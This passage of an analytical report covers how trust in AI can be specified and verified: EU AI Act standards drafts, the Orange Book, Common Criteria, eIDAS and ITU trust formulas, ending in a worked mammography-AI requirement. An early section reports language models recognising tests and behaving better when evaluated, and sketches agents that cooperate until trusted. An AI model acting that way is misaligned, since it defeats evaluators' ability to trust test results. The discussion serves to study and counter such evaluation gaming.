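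An AI system can also be a player in a limited sense. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models competition between an AI system that seeks its users' approval and one that tries to reduce harm to the community, even if that means refusing some requests. Users talk about their experiences and may switch systems. The model doesn't require either system to want anything, because users' choices determine which one spreads. Under some conditions the harm-reducing system wins, but if its measure of harm differs from what the community values, its winning can leave people worse off and hard to rescue.

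Training can give an AI agent something closer to a strategy of its own. Developers reward some behaviour during training, which makes it more likely in future. If an agent can tell when someone is evaluating it, training may teach it to behave well then and differently at other times. It would then resemble the player who cooperates until trusted, although nobody at the company had planned this. A fine would have no direct effect on the agent, but the company could still be fined for releasing it, so the company's incentive to find the problem still matters.

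### When a model recognises a test

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside researchers reported that some language models could often tell a test from ordinary use. Some behaved better when they appeared to recognise a test, and in some experiments they behaved worse when researchers suppressed that recognition. This evidence covers only certain models and tests, so it does not show that every good result is misleading.

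In an earlier example, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in 2015 of installing software in diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Engineers installed that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so questioning the developer's staff might reveal nothing.

A test is less informative when models can recognise it, just as a sign of trustworthiness is less informative when untrustworthy parties can easily copy it. Suppose 10% of models would misbehave in real use, and 95% of well-behaved models pass a test. If the bad models can't recognise the test and only 20% of them pass, about 2% of the models that pass are bad. If they can recognise it and 90% of them pass, that figure rises to nearly 10%. This is almost the same as the rate before testing, so a pass gives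 the developer almost no information about how the model will behave.

One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. Another is to check a random sample of the model's real work, so that good behaviour during a check directly serves users. This is the occasional checking used in the repeated game. It has the same delay before anyone notices a problem, so it suits tasks where one bad action does limited damage. A mammography AI that only scores images is unlikely to recognise a test, but its provider could tune it to a regulator's test images if they were always the same. The regulator could prevent that by using new images each time.

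### Incentives outside the definition

A game-theoretic account of trust specifies the players, their possible actions, their payoffs and what they can observe. The EU guidelines, the OECD principles, the NIST framework and the ISO definition describe properties of AI systems or expectations about them. None includes what a provider gains by breaking a requirement or loses if caught. A reader would have to add these payoffs, so the definitions do not match the account.

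The enforcement parts of the AI Act do contain incentives. They identify the provider and the authorities, attach fines to particular duties, and let authorities take products off the market. Someone who knew a provider's turnover and what it would save by skipping a duty could calculate how likely detection must be to deter it. But the Act does not set the share of providers to audit or the share of violations an audit must find. An authority could publish the share of providers it plans to audit, and estimate the share of violations its audits find by testing its auditors on systems with known faults.

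## What trustworthiness became in standards and tests

An auditor can find a violation only if the rules set a minimum level for a system to meet. The main international report on AI trustworthiness, TR 24028, sets no such level, because ISO/IEC put specifying levels outside the report's scope. The report surveys ways to assess accuracy, reliability and other properties, so a hospital could learn from it how to test a mammography AI, but not what result to accept.

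Europe's standards bodies had more reason to be exact, because companies will use their standards to show that they comply with the AI Act. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations for general and electrical standards, is writing them.

### One framework becomes five parts

The committee first planned a single trustworthiness standard. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a notice from the German standards institute DIN, dates the project from March 2024. The notice describes "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning general rules for every industry, and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders and uses. The framework was meant to be an entry point to more detailed standards, according to StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard*. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* says it also had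 to cover five separate requests from the European Commission, on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

The single document was split into parts. In May 2025, DIN opened a project for a Part 2 on accuracy and robustness. Part 1 still combined the other three subjects that December, when AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, referred to it in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that each of those three subjects had its own part by July 2026. Transparency was now Part 2. In August, DIN opened separate projects for accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5.

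The table matches the seven requirements of the 2019 EU guidelines with the closest European standards. "Out for comment" means that a draft is at the enquiry stage, when national members and the public can respond to it.

| 2019 requirement | Closest standards | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Draft; German comment period ended 7 October 2026 |
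| Technical robustness and safety | prEN 18229-4, accuracy; prEN 18229-5, robustness | Projects opened 4 August 2026 |
| | prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Out for comment from May 2026 |
| Privacy and data governance | prEN 18284, datasets | In development, July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2, transparency | German draft edition dated January 2027 |
| | prEN 18229-1, logging | Out for comment from May 2026 |
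| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | prEN 18283, bias | In development, July 2026 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | prEN 18287, environmental impact | In development, July 2026 |
| Accountability | EN 18286, quality management | Published July 2026; cited in the Official Journal 14 October 2026 |

Another draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), went out for comment in May 2026 and covers risks across all these subjects.

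The split made the work more concrete, but the descriptions no longer include the method planned in 2024 for adapting requirements to particular stakeholders. Such a method matters because a doctor and a patient can need different things from the same AI. The current scope of Part 4, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy in any sector. Part 1's scope uses the same wording for logging.

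In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a draft that gets a positive result at the enquiry stage can skip the final vote. The committee would then deal with any comments in the next version, so a provider could be following a standard whose faults reviewers had already pointed out.

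### What the logging draft asks for

The May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists 26 terms, including "harm", "performance" and "traceability" but not "trust" or "trustworthiness". "Integrity" appears, but it describes information, as it did in the 2019 guidelines.

The draft's duties depend partly on the hazardous situations a provider has identified. The provider must decide how much traceability suits the system's intended purpose, then answer questions about those situations, including whether any resulting harm is irreversible. If it is, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

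For a mammography AI, the answer should be yes, since a missed cancer can become untreatable. Kelly and colleagues counted cancers found over 39 months, so logs covering the same cases would have to be kept for at least that long. The AI Act requires only that companies keep logs for an "appropriate" period of at least six months. The draft replaces "appropriate" with a period that an inspector can work out from the disease. But the rule covers only hazards the provider has identified, so the inspector would also have to check the provider's list of hazards.

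Canada's government uses a similar test for its own automated decisions. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared AI policies from five countries and found that Canada expects less explanation when a decision's effects are brief and reversible than when they are permanent. Reversibility is a useful criterion because people can often judge it without agreeing on how to weigh one harm against another.

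The logs should let an authority or the provider check afterwards whether the AI was working as the version that went on sale, and within its intended purpose. If a hospital missed a cancer, the logs might show that it was running an untested update, or using the AI on machines that the provider's instructions didn't cover. They might also show that the hospital was using the tested version as instructed and the AI missed the cancer anyway. To learn whether the AI misses too many cancers, someone has to follow up the patients and compare the share it caught with a set minimum.

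The draft also lists changes in prediction accuracy among the events that logs can record. Screening software can't detect such a change by itself, because it has no record of which of the women it cleared later developed cancer. A hospital would have to send that information back.

Some duties in the AI Act are already specific enough for a checklist. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 12 requires records of the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the result. The draft standard could therefore set a separate requirement for each item.

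They had less guidance on risk. One purpose of logging is to identify situations in which an AI presents a risk beyond what is considered "reasonable and acceptable". That phrase comes from a 2019 regulation on product checks. It includes a standard of reasonableness, which Article 9 of the AI Act omits, but doesn't specify whose judgement counts.

### Testing the person as well as the software

Human oversight is harder to record than a version number, because a doctor can be at the screen without overseeing the system. The draft of Part 3, whose contents list appears in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), divides oversight into what engineers can build and what people have to do. It has clauses on letting people disregard, override or reverse an AI's output, and on putting the system into a safe state. Others cover the time available to react, overload, and cases where nobody could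 intervene quickly enough.

It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. The hospital could test for this as Dratsch did with radiologists, by mixing wrong suggestions with correct ones and comparing how often doctors read the images correctly in each case. Inexperienced radiologists in that experiment did far worse when the suggestions were wrong. An inspector who checked only for an override button would have missed this problem.

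Such a test comes closer to measuring trust than anything in the logging draft, because it shows whether a doctor's reliance on the AI changes when the AI is wrong. It would still need a limit on how many wrong suggestions doctors may accept, and a hospital could pass by testing doctors with mistakes that are easy to spot.

### How a provider claims conformity

A provider of a high-risk system has two main routes to market under the AI Act. In a self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. On the other route, a notified body, which is an independent organisation approved by a national authority, examines the evidence first.

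Most of the stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, need only a self-assessment by the provider before reaching the market. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body unless the provider has applied the relevant harmonised standards. AI in a medical device follows the medical device procedure, and it counts as high-risk only if those rules already require an outside assessment. A mammography AI that counts as high-risk would therefore need an outside assessment.

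Once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. They can still challenge the provider's claim to conform if they find evidence against it. A provider may also prove conformity in another way, but it then has to explain why its method is good enough.

The first standard written to support the AI Act was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal cited it (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The standard covers how a company manages itself. A provider of mammography AI that follows it can be presumed to have an adequate quality management system, but its AI can't be presumed to find enough cancers.

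The October 2025 draft standard in CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) states that quality can mean compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. Bareis complained that the Act treats conformity as the mark of trustworthiness, and the draft treats quality the same way. The draft defines "effectiveness" as how far a company carries out its plans and achieves the planned results. By that definition, a company that planned to find 70% of cancers and did so would be fully effective.

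The standard is more useful on how the provider behaves after a sale. The draft has clauses on monitoring products in use, reporting serious incidents and correcting failures to meet a requirement. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the result as "practical processes which can be verified". An auditor could pick five past faults and check how long the provider took to report each one.

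In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, a written procedure mainly shows that the provider is able to warn a hospital. A record of prompt warnings is also some evidence that the provider is willing to. The auditor would learn more from warnings that cost the provider sales than from warnings about trivial faults.

### What "appropriate" accuracy leaves to the provider

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and makes providers declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. A provider therefore has to choose a metric before choosing a level. Overall accuracy would be a poor metric for screening women for a disease that few of them have, because an AI that cleared every woman would still score highly.

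The provider also chooses the test images, the period over which cancers are counted, and the minimum figure it will accept. A hospital can check the declared figure against its own results, but it cannot use Article 15 alone to show that an honestly declared figure is too low.

Part 4 may narrow the choice, but a standard for every sector can hardly set one minimum for both mammograms and job applications. It could require every provider to justify its metric and its minimum. Another draft on the Luxembourg list, prEN 18281, covers how to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision and could make two mammography products easier to compare. Someone would still have to choose the pass mark, and for a medical device that is likely to be the provider and its notified body, case by case.

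### The same words in research papers

Standards writers depend on researchers to invent the measurements, so it matters whether the two groups mean the same things by the same terms. Probasco, Toney and Curlee investigated this at Georgetown University in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (2023). The title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who doubts that a word his companion keeps using means what the companion thinks it means.

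They built a list of 13 keywords from NIST's framework, adding "trust" and dropping "valid" and "accurate", which appear in papers about almost anything. Of 2,324,124 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, 322,209 (14%) had at least one keyword in the title or abstract. For each keyword, they then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021, 650 in all.

| Keyword | Papers using it roughly as NIST does | Main other use |
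|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Two-thirds | Resilience of something else, such as supply chains or pigs |
| Reliability | More than half | Using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine |
| Safety | About half | Using AI to make building, medicine or manufacturing safer |
| Security | About a third | Using AI for cybersecurity |
| Bias | About a third | Technical parts of a model, as in "weights and biases" |

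A government that measured research on discrimination by counting papers containing "bias" could therefore overestimate it threefold. The mistake is easy to make because the government and the papers use the same word. However, the 50 most cited papers may not be typical of the rest, and the search covered only English.

Most papers used "robustness" as NIST does, but they tended to report that one method was more robust than another. A standard needs an absolute level, because the most robust mammography AI on the market could still fail on blurred images.

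Toney-Wails and colleagues extended the study by reading ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States. Six terms appeared consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The researchers found broad agreement on what terms meant, but larger differences in how much attention the terms received. In 2021, "reliability" appeared in 14,812 of the research papers and "accountability" in 276. Policymakers were asking for accountability, but most of the leading papers on it discussed the concept instead of proposing a way to achieve it.

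Researchers who do study trustworthiness directly often leave their measurements untested. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) screened 235 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI and society, and kept the 43 that dealt with it in substance. Of those, 34 reported no explicit verification or validation. About a third of the 43 were normative, and a philosophical argument may not need validation. But even if all of those roughly 14 papers were among the 34, around 20 of the other 29 would still have no explicit verification or validation.

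Mehrotra and colleagues also found researchers confusing trust with trustworthiness. Some studies measured how often people's answers agreed with the AI's. If a radiologist accepts an AI's wrong suggestion, her agreement counts as trust, but it isn't evidence that the AI is trustworthy. A standard that used this measure would reward persuasive products.

The ethics researchers had different priorities from the engineers. Transparency appeared as a dimension of trustworthiness in 21 of the 43 papers, while reliability and safety each appeared in three. The comparison with the Georgetown study is rough because one study counted keywords and the other classified papers. Still, a standards writer would find many engineering papers on whether a system keeps working and many ethics papers on transparency, but few that test both on the same system.

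### Turning the AI Act into benchmarks

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to score large language models against the AI Act in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They derived technical requirements from each of six principles in the Act and matched the requirements with existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They then tested 12 models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness.

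The mapping makes an interpretation of the law explicit. A critic can argue that a fairness benchmark tests the wrong thing, which is difficult to do with the words "unfair bias". But some requirements, including explainability, had no suitable test. The six principles also omit accountability, the seventh requirement in the EU guidelines. This is understandable, because questioning a model cannot establish who will compensate a patient.

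A benchmark score can also show compliance only if there is a minimum score to meet. Suppose a model treats men and women alike in 95 of 100 pairs of test questions. The Act doesn't specify whether five differences are too many, and the answer might depend on whether the model is suggesting films or sorting job applications. The 12 models are now far out of date, and a developer can train a newer one on public test questions, so anyone still using the benchmarks would have to replace the questions regularly.

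### Procedures before performance

The European standards have progressed furthest on topics that are easiest to describe for every industry at once. Work on quality management is finished, and the drafts on logging and human oversight include duties that an inspector could check. Accuracy and robustness, which researchers have studied far more than accountability, became separate projects only in August 2026.

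Accuracy is easy to measure once someone has chosen the task, the patients and the minimum acceptable score, but those choices differ between industries and often between hospitals. A reporting procedure, however, can look much the same at a company that reads mammograms and one that ranks job applicants. The order in which standards are appearing therefore depends on what a committee can agree on for every industry, and is a poor guide to what matters most to a patient.

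The standards and tests now mostly leave out the patient. An annex to the draft of EN 18286 describes consulting people whose fundamental rights an AI may affect, but the annex is informative, so providers need not follow it. Otherwise, inspectors look at the company's procedures, the system's records and the doctor's controls. Even if a provider passed all these checks and reported its system's accuracy honestly, a woman deciding whether to attend screening would still have no standard for how many missed cancers are too many.

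## Earlier standards that made trust testable

Governments have set testable standards for trust before, though for narrower tasks than finding cancers. In the 1980s the US military graded computers by how far it could trust them to protect secret data. EU countries publish lists of companies that people can trust to confirm who signed an electronic document. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has tried to express trust in a network as a single number, with less success.

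### A computer that keeps secrets

The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances. Its central rule was that nobody could access classified information without the right clearance. To enforce the rule, a computer had to label its files, identify its users and record actions that affected security. The controls also had to resist tampering, and outsiders had to be able to examine them. An inspector could test the rule by logging in as a user with a low clearance and trying to open a secret file.

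For the higher grades, the manufacturer had to express the rule as a mathematical model. The best-known model, by David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, gives every program and every file a level. A program may read files only at its own level or below, and write to files only at its own level or above. The restriction on writing stops a malicious program from copying a secret into a file that anyone can read. If a computer starts by obeying both rules and no permitted step can break them, it will obey them after any number of steps.

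| Class | Name | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| D | Minimal protection | None; for products that fail the other classes |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users control who can open their files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | A record of what each user did |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Labels and clearances that users can't override |
| B2 | Structured protection | A formal model of the rule, and a search for hidden ways to leak data |
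| B3 | Security domains | A security core simple enough to analyse thoroughly |
| A1 | Verified design | Formal evidence that the design fits the model |

An A1 system has the same security features as a B3 system, but comes with better evidence that they work correctly.

A rating also covered only the product. The Department of Defense warned that a rating did not approve a computer for any particular use, so officials still had to assess the whole system where it would be used before putting classified data on it. The Swiss mammography study shows why hospitals need a similar second step, since the AI had a CE mark and still did worse on Philips machines.

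### Claims that the seller writes

The Orange Book's rule suited the military better than it suited a bank, which may worry more about someone changing an account balance than about someone reading it. Its international successor, the Common Criteria (2022), dates from the 1990s and lets the seller write the claim in a document called a security target. The seller identifies the product and version, the threats it should resist, the policies it should enforce and the assumptions about its surroundings. The seller then lists security requirements that address those threats and policies. A laboratory tests the product against the list, and a national body certifies the result. Buyers can also write a protection profile, which is a shared set of requirements for one type of product.

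The seller also chooses how much evidence to provide. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) describes the evaluation assurance levels as ready-made sets of assurance requirements. They run from EAL1, which involves basic testing of what the product does, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A higher level means that evaluators examined the seller's claim more thoroughly, though the claim may still be modest.

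Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002. The protection profile behind it assumed well-managed users who were not hostile, and covered only accidental or casual attempts to break in. The certificate was therefore useful to an office facing few threats, but was little evidence that the system could resist determined attackers on the internet. US officials later moved away from general assurance levels and required products to meet a profile written for their type, which makes it harder for sellers to choose an easy claim.

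Evaluation was also slow and expensive. Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in July 1995, when Microsoft was already selling version 3.51, and the rating applied only to a computer with no network connection. Digital Equipment Corporation worked on an A1 system for most of the 1980s and cancelled it in 1990 before putting it on general sale. By then, US policy had shifted from funding research on secure systems to evaluating commercial ones, as *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes. Manufacturers therefore had to earn back the cost of a high rating from the few customers who needed one.

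### Companies that confirm a signature

Suppose the director of a Finnish AI provider electronically signs a contract with a Spanish hospital. Nobody at the hospital has met her, so it relies on an outside company that checked her identity and issued a certificate linking her to the signature. The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation calls issuing such certificates a trust service. The hospital is the trustor, the certificate company is the trustee, and the task is to confirm whose signature it is.

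A company that wants to offer a "qualified" trust service must first pass an audit by an accredited body. The national supervisor then reviews the audit report, and the company can start only once its country has added the service to a public trusted list. The company must pay for a new audit at least every 24 months, and the supervisor can order an extra audit or withdraw the qualified status. The lists are machine-readable, so the hospital's software can check whether the service was qualified when the director signed.

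The regulation makes trust service providers liable for damage they cause, intentionally or through negligence, by breaking its rules. Someone who sues an ordinary provider has to prove the intention or negligence, but a qualified provider has to disprove it. Suppose a careless identity check would cost the hospital €100,000, and the change in the burden of proof raises the hospital's chance of winning in court from 30% to 70%. The provider's expected bill rises from €30,000 to €70,000, so a better check that costs €50,000 becomes worth paying for. A provider can limit its liability by telling customers in advance what they may not use the service for, which discourages it from promising too much.

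Audits can still miss serious weaknesses. DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company that had passed audits under earlier rules, issued hundreds of false certificates in 2011 after an attacker broke into its systems. Browser makers stopped accepting its certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

The task is also much narrower than the word "trust" suggests. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, but the Finnish director could use it to sign a false statement about her AI's accuracy without any failure by the certificate company.

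### An index that began without a formula

The ITU's *Trust in ICT* (2017), a collection of its work on information and communication technology, defines trust as measurable belief or confidence, based on past experience and expectations of the future. This definition is close to the probabilistic account. The collection also borrows ability, integrity and benevolence from the Mayer model, but it assigns technical properties to them oddly, listing accuracy under integrity and availability under benevolence. A network that rarely goes down would therefore seem more benevolent, even if its owner kept it running only for the money.

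The calculation has several steps:

1. The evaluator collects data on the trustee's attributes, from first-hand knowledge, past experience and reputation.
2. The evaluator combines the attributes into indicators, some objective and some subjective.
3. The indicators make up a trust index, which the ITU compares to a stock market index.
4. The trustor uses the index and the indicators to arrive at her own trust value, and then decides.

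Separating the index from the trustor's own value is sensible, because two people can read the same evidence and have different things to lose. But a stock market index has published rules for choosing and weighting companies. In a technical report in the collection, the ITU argued that the method for computing a trust index "should be clearly defined". Four years later, its standards arm, ITU-T, devoted a recommendation to the index. *A trust index model for information and communication technology infrastructures and services* (2021) lists indicators but puts "the mechanics for trust index calculation" outside its scope, on the grounds that trust evaluation depends on the application.

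A formula appeared the following year, for telephone and data networks that run themselves with little human help. ITU-T's *Trustworthiness evaluation for autonomous networks including IMT-2020 and beyond* (2022) is an informative document from a focus group, so nobody has to follow it. (IMT-2020 is the ITU's name for 5G.) The trustor is whoever has the authority to let the network govern itself, and the formula is:

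**trust value = the sum of weight × metric, with weights that add up to 1**

The six basic metrics are accuracy, stability, controllability, resilience, interpretability and adaptability. Each is itself a weighted sum of sub-metrics, many of which are simple fractions. "Precision", for example, is the number of interactions with accurate results divided by the total number of interactions. The weights depend on the use and the trustor, but are equal unless someone has a reason to change them.

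The evaluation of a network that plans its own services uses four metrics, one of which, accuracy, has three sub-metrics. With equal weights, the sub-metric precision counts for one-twelfth of the total (1/4 × 1/3). If precision, the share of accurate results, fell from 95% to 35%, the trust value would fall by only 0.05. NIST's withdrawn equation has the same weakness, in that a large drop in one measure can have little effect on the total.

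Some of the fractions also raise the score when they should lower it. "Interruption" is the time a network was interrupted divided by its total running time, and the formula adds it to the stability score. Applied as written, the formula would give a network interrupted half the time a trust value about 0.04 higher than one never interrupted. An evaluator would have to reverse the fraction first, but the formula has no step for this.

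The focus group added a safeguard against averaging. A network can be trusted only if it satisfies five basic principles, including safety and robustness, and its trust value reaches a benchmark. The document does not specify the benchmark, but it sets a few absolute limits, such as a ban on destroying existing facilities when a network installs new services. An inspector could check that ban more easily than the trust value.

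The ITU's definition resembles the probabilistic account, and its list of properties comes from the Mayer model. But its formula is closest to NIST's equation without the division by risk. Unlike Jøsang's model, the formula doesn't distinguish 9 accurate results out of 10 from 900 out of 1,000. ITU-T also warns that trust values are comparable only if the evaluation conditions were the same. The many competing models of trust use different approaches, which is a further difficulty for network operators. ITU-T's *Assessing trust evaluation models for telecommunication networks* (2024) offers them metrics for assessing the models.

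One alternative is to report several values instead of one. *An Overview of Trust Standards for Communication Networks and Future Digital World* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes an internet standard that does this for online identity. The standard separately reports how someone proved who they were, what credential they used, how the issuer managed it and how the result was passed on. A website can then require strong proof of identity, however high the other values are.

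*Trust in ICT* treats indicators as constantly changing, but *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust in Communications* (2024) points out that a value valid only at the moment of measurement is of little use. The paper suggests using a fixed value to compare systems and a changing one to decide whether to trust a system now. For a mammography AI, the fixed value could be one version's result on a standard set of images, and the changing value could be the hospital's own results from recent months.

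### The eight questions again

The table shows how far each of these schemes answers the eight questions about trust. The last column refers to the focus group's formula.

| Question | Orange Book | Common Criteria | Qualified trust services | ITU-T formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trusts? | Military users and buyers | Buyers of the product | Anyone who relies on the service | Whoever may let the network run itself |
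| Whom? | A computer product | A named version of a product | A listed company | A network or part of one |
| For what task? | Keeping data from people without clearance | Meeting the listed security requirements | A defined service, such as confirming a signature | A named activity, such as planning |
| In what conditions? | Those of the evaluation, then of each site | The stated assumptions | Within the stated limits on use | Those of the evaluation |
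| With what at stake? | Classified and other sensitive data | Whatever the stated threats could harm | Damage to people who rely on the service | Open |
| On what evidence? | Examination and tests, with formal methods at the top | The chosen level of evaluation | An audit at least every 24 months | Scores from people or software |
| Why would the trustee comply? | To win military sales | To win sales that require a certificate | Liability, and loss of its listing | Open |
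| How much is enough? | The class the buyer requires | Every listed requirement, at the chosen level | Every legal requirement | Open; the evaluator needs a benchmark |

The Orange Book and the Common Criteria fit Jacovi's contract model well, because they put the contract in writing before anyone tests the product. eIDAS adds the incentives that are part of a game-theoretic model of trust. None of the three requires an estimate of how likely the trustee is to fail.

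### What carries over to AI

A hospital could already use several of these ideas for a mammography AI. Radiologists and patients could write a protection profile for such products, so that providers didn't choose their own claims. A public list could show which versions had passed, and on which makes of machine. The hospital's software could check the list before displaying a score, and withhold the score if the image came from a machine that wasn't covered. Wang and colleagues also describe security chips that can reliably report what software a computer is running, which would help the hospital confirm that it had the approved version.

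Liability would be harder to carry over to AI. A certificate company that confirms the wrong person's identity has usually made a traceable mistake. But even a good mammography AI misses some cancers, so one missed cancer is weak evidence of negligence. A court would need to know whether the AI's miss rate was higher than the provider had promised.

A general-purpose language model is harder to evaluate. The rule about clearances either allows or forbids every attempt to open a file on a computer. But a doctor might ask a language model to draft a discharge letter, explain a scan and suggest a dose. Nobody has written down the correct response to every possible request, so an evaluator has no complete specification to test the model against. For the model's general behaviour, developers also can't produce the formal evidence that A1 required. That evidence depends on a written design, and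 developers train a language model instead of specifying what it will do in each case.

One solution is to evaluate the model for a single use, such as drafting discharge letters. The evidence would then apply only to that use. If a hospital also let doctors ask the model about doses, it would be relying on the model for a use nobody had evaluated.

The Orange Book suggests another approach: avoid trusting most of the system. It predicts that in the best products, a small security core will be strong enough for most other components to be "completely untrusted". A hospital could put a language model behind a separate program that gives it only the current patient's records. If the model had no other access to patient records and could not tamper with the program, it could not reveal another patient's records, however it behaved. This would protect confidentiality, but the discharge letter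 could still be wrong.

Updates would make either approach more expensive. If an evaluation takes a year and the provider releases a new model every few months, the hospital has to choose between an old certified version and a better uncertified one, much as buyers of Windows NT did in 1995.

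## What a verifiable trust requirement must specify

Inspectors could test a computer against the Orange Book because its central rule specified who could open which files. A hospital that wants to test its mammography AI the same way has to write its own rule. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) explains that a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

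Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, collected the difficulties British researchers face in writing such rules for driverless cars, drones, medical AI and other autonomous systems. They complained that developers often specify machine-learning systems by how well the systems optimise some score, instead of by what the people affected need. They left the question of how to express those needs formally for later work.

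### Eleven fields

The eight questions about trust can serve as the fields of a requirement, because each answer is a necessary input to at least one formal model. Verification adds three more fields.

| Field | Where the need comes from | What the answer is for |
|---|---|---|
| Who trusts? | Socio-cognitive models | Identifying the goal that the trustee should serve |
| Whom? | Game-theoretic models | Identifying the party whose choices matter |
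| For what task? | The contract model | Deciding what counts as keeping the contract |
| In what conditions? | Probabilistic models | Deciding which past cases resemble the next one |
| With what at stake? | Coleman's rule | Working out how high the probability must be |
| On what evidence? | Probabilistic models | Estimating the probability |
| Why would the trustee comply? | Game-theoretic models | Comparing the payoffs from honesty and cheating |
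| How much is enough? | Probabilistic models | Turning an estimate into a pass or a failure |
| Who checks? | Verification | Stopping the party that profits from a pass from awarding it |
| How long does the result stay valid? | Verification | Stopping an old result from covering a changed system |
| What follows from failure? | Verification | Making a failed test change what people do |

The validity period matters most for systems that keep changing. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that existing standards are based on the assumption that developers can fully define requirements before a system goes into use. They call for certification that continues during use for systems that adapt afterwards.

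### From one sentence to a requirement

The hospital could start with the sentence "the system shall be trustworthy" and replace it, one field at a time, with a requirement that an inspector could check. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Field | Wording |
|---|---|
| Who trusts? | Each radiologist at this hospital shall have grounds to trust |
| Whom? | version 4.2 of the AI, at its standard threshold, |
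| For what task? | to clear women whom she would otherwise recall. She makes her own decision before seeing the AI's output. A clearance is correct if the woman has no cancer that follow-up tests would find now or that would appear within 12 months. |
| In what conditions? | This applies to routine screening of women aged 50 to 70, on each make of machine that the hospital uses. |
| With what at stake? | The hospital considers a delay in treating cancer 19 times as bad as a needless recall. |
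| On what evidence? | For each make, the hospital collects consecutive cases until the AI has cleared 59 women. All these women still have the follow-up tests. |
| Why would the trustee comply? | The provider must report every fault within a week of finding it, and owes the hospital €500,000 for each fault it hides. |
| How much is enough? | All 59 clearances must be correct, which supports a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The AI must also clear at least 40% of the women in the test. |
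| Who checks? | An assessor whom the provider neither chooses nor pays selects the cases and counts the results. |
| How long does the result stay valid? | A pass lasts for two years, or until someone changes the version, the threshold or the machines. |
| What follows from failure? | If the AI fails on one make, radiologists ignore its clearances on that make. The provider may not repeat the test with the same version. |

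The radiologist has to decide before seeing the AI's output because it could influence her. If she saw a low score before reading the image, she might never consider recalling the woman, and the hospital would no longer know which women the requirement covered.

The hospital could instead have required the AI to agree with an expert. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that developers sometimes have little else to aim for, because radiologists have never written down everything they look for. But an AI and an expert can both miss the same cancer, so the hospital's requirement counts cancers rather than agreement.

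Abeywickrama and colleagues would also want the conditions to include different operators and degrees of severity. An AI might clear women correctly when all the cancers in the test are large, but miss small ones. The hospital could add a field for tumour size, but it would then need enough cases of each size.

People leave some conditions out because they seem too obvious to mention. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Given this rule, software that designs robot controls reports that the task is impossible, because nothing in the rule prevents a wall from moving into the robot. The mammography requirement likewise assumes that each image belongs to the woman whose name is on the screen.

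By Coleman's rule, the hospital's figure of 19 gives the required 95%. A patient who considers the delay 49 times as bad as the recall needs 98%, so the AI's passing the hospital's test does not show that she should accept its clearance. She would need her own requirement, with a larger test.

### Why 59 cases

Suppose the AI's clearances are correct exactly 95% of the time. The chance that 59 independent clearances are all correct is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%. If the AI is worse, the chance is smaller still. An AI that falls short of 95% therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing, which is what "95% confidence" means here. With 58 cases, the chance would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high. The general formula for a test with no failures is:

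**number of cases ≥ log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(required success rate)**

For 95% confidence in a 95% success rate, this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59.

In Jøsang and Ismail's model, 19 cases without an error were enough to raise the expected value above 0.95. But an AI that is right only 90% of the time would get through 19 cases without an error about one time in seven, and through 59 cases about one time in 500.

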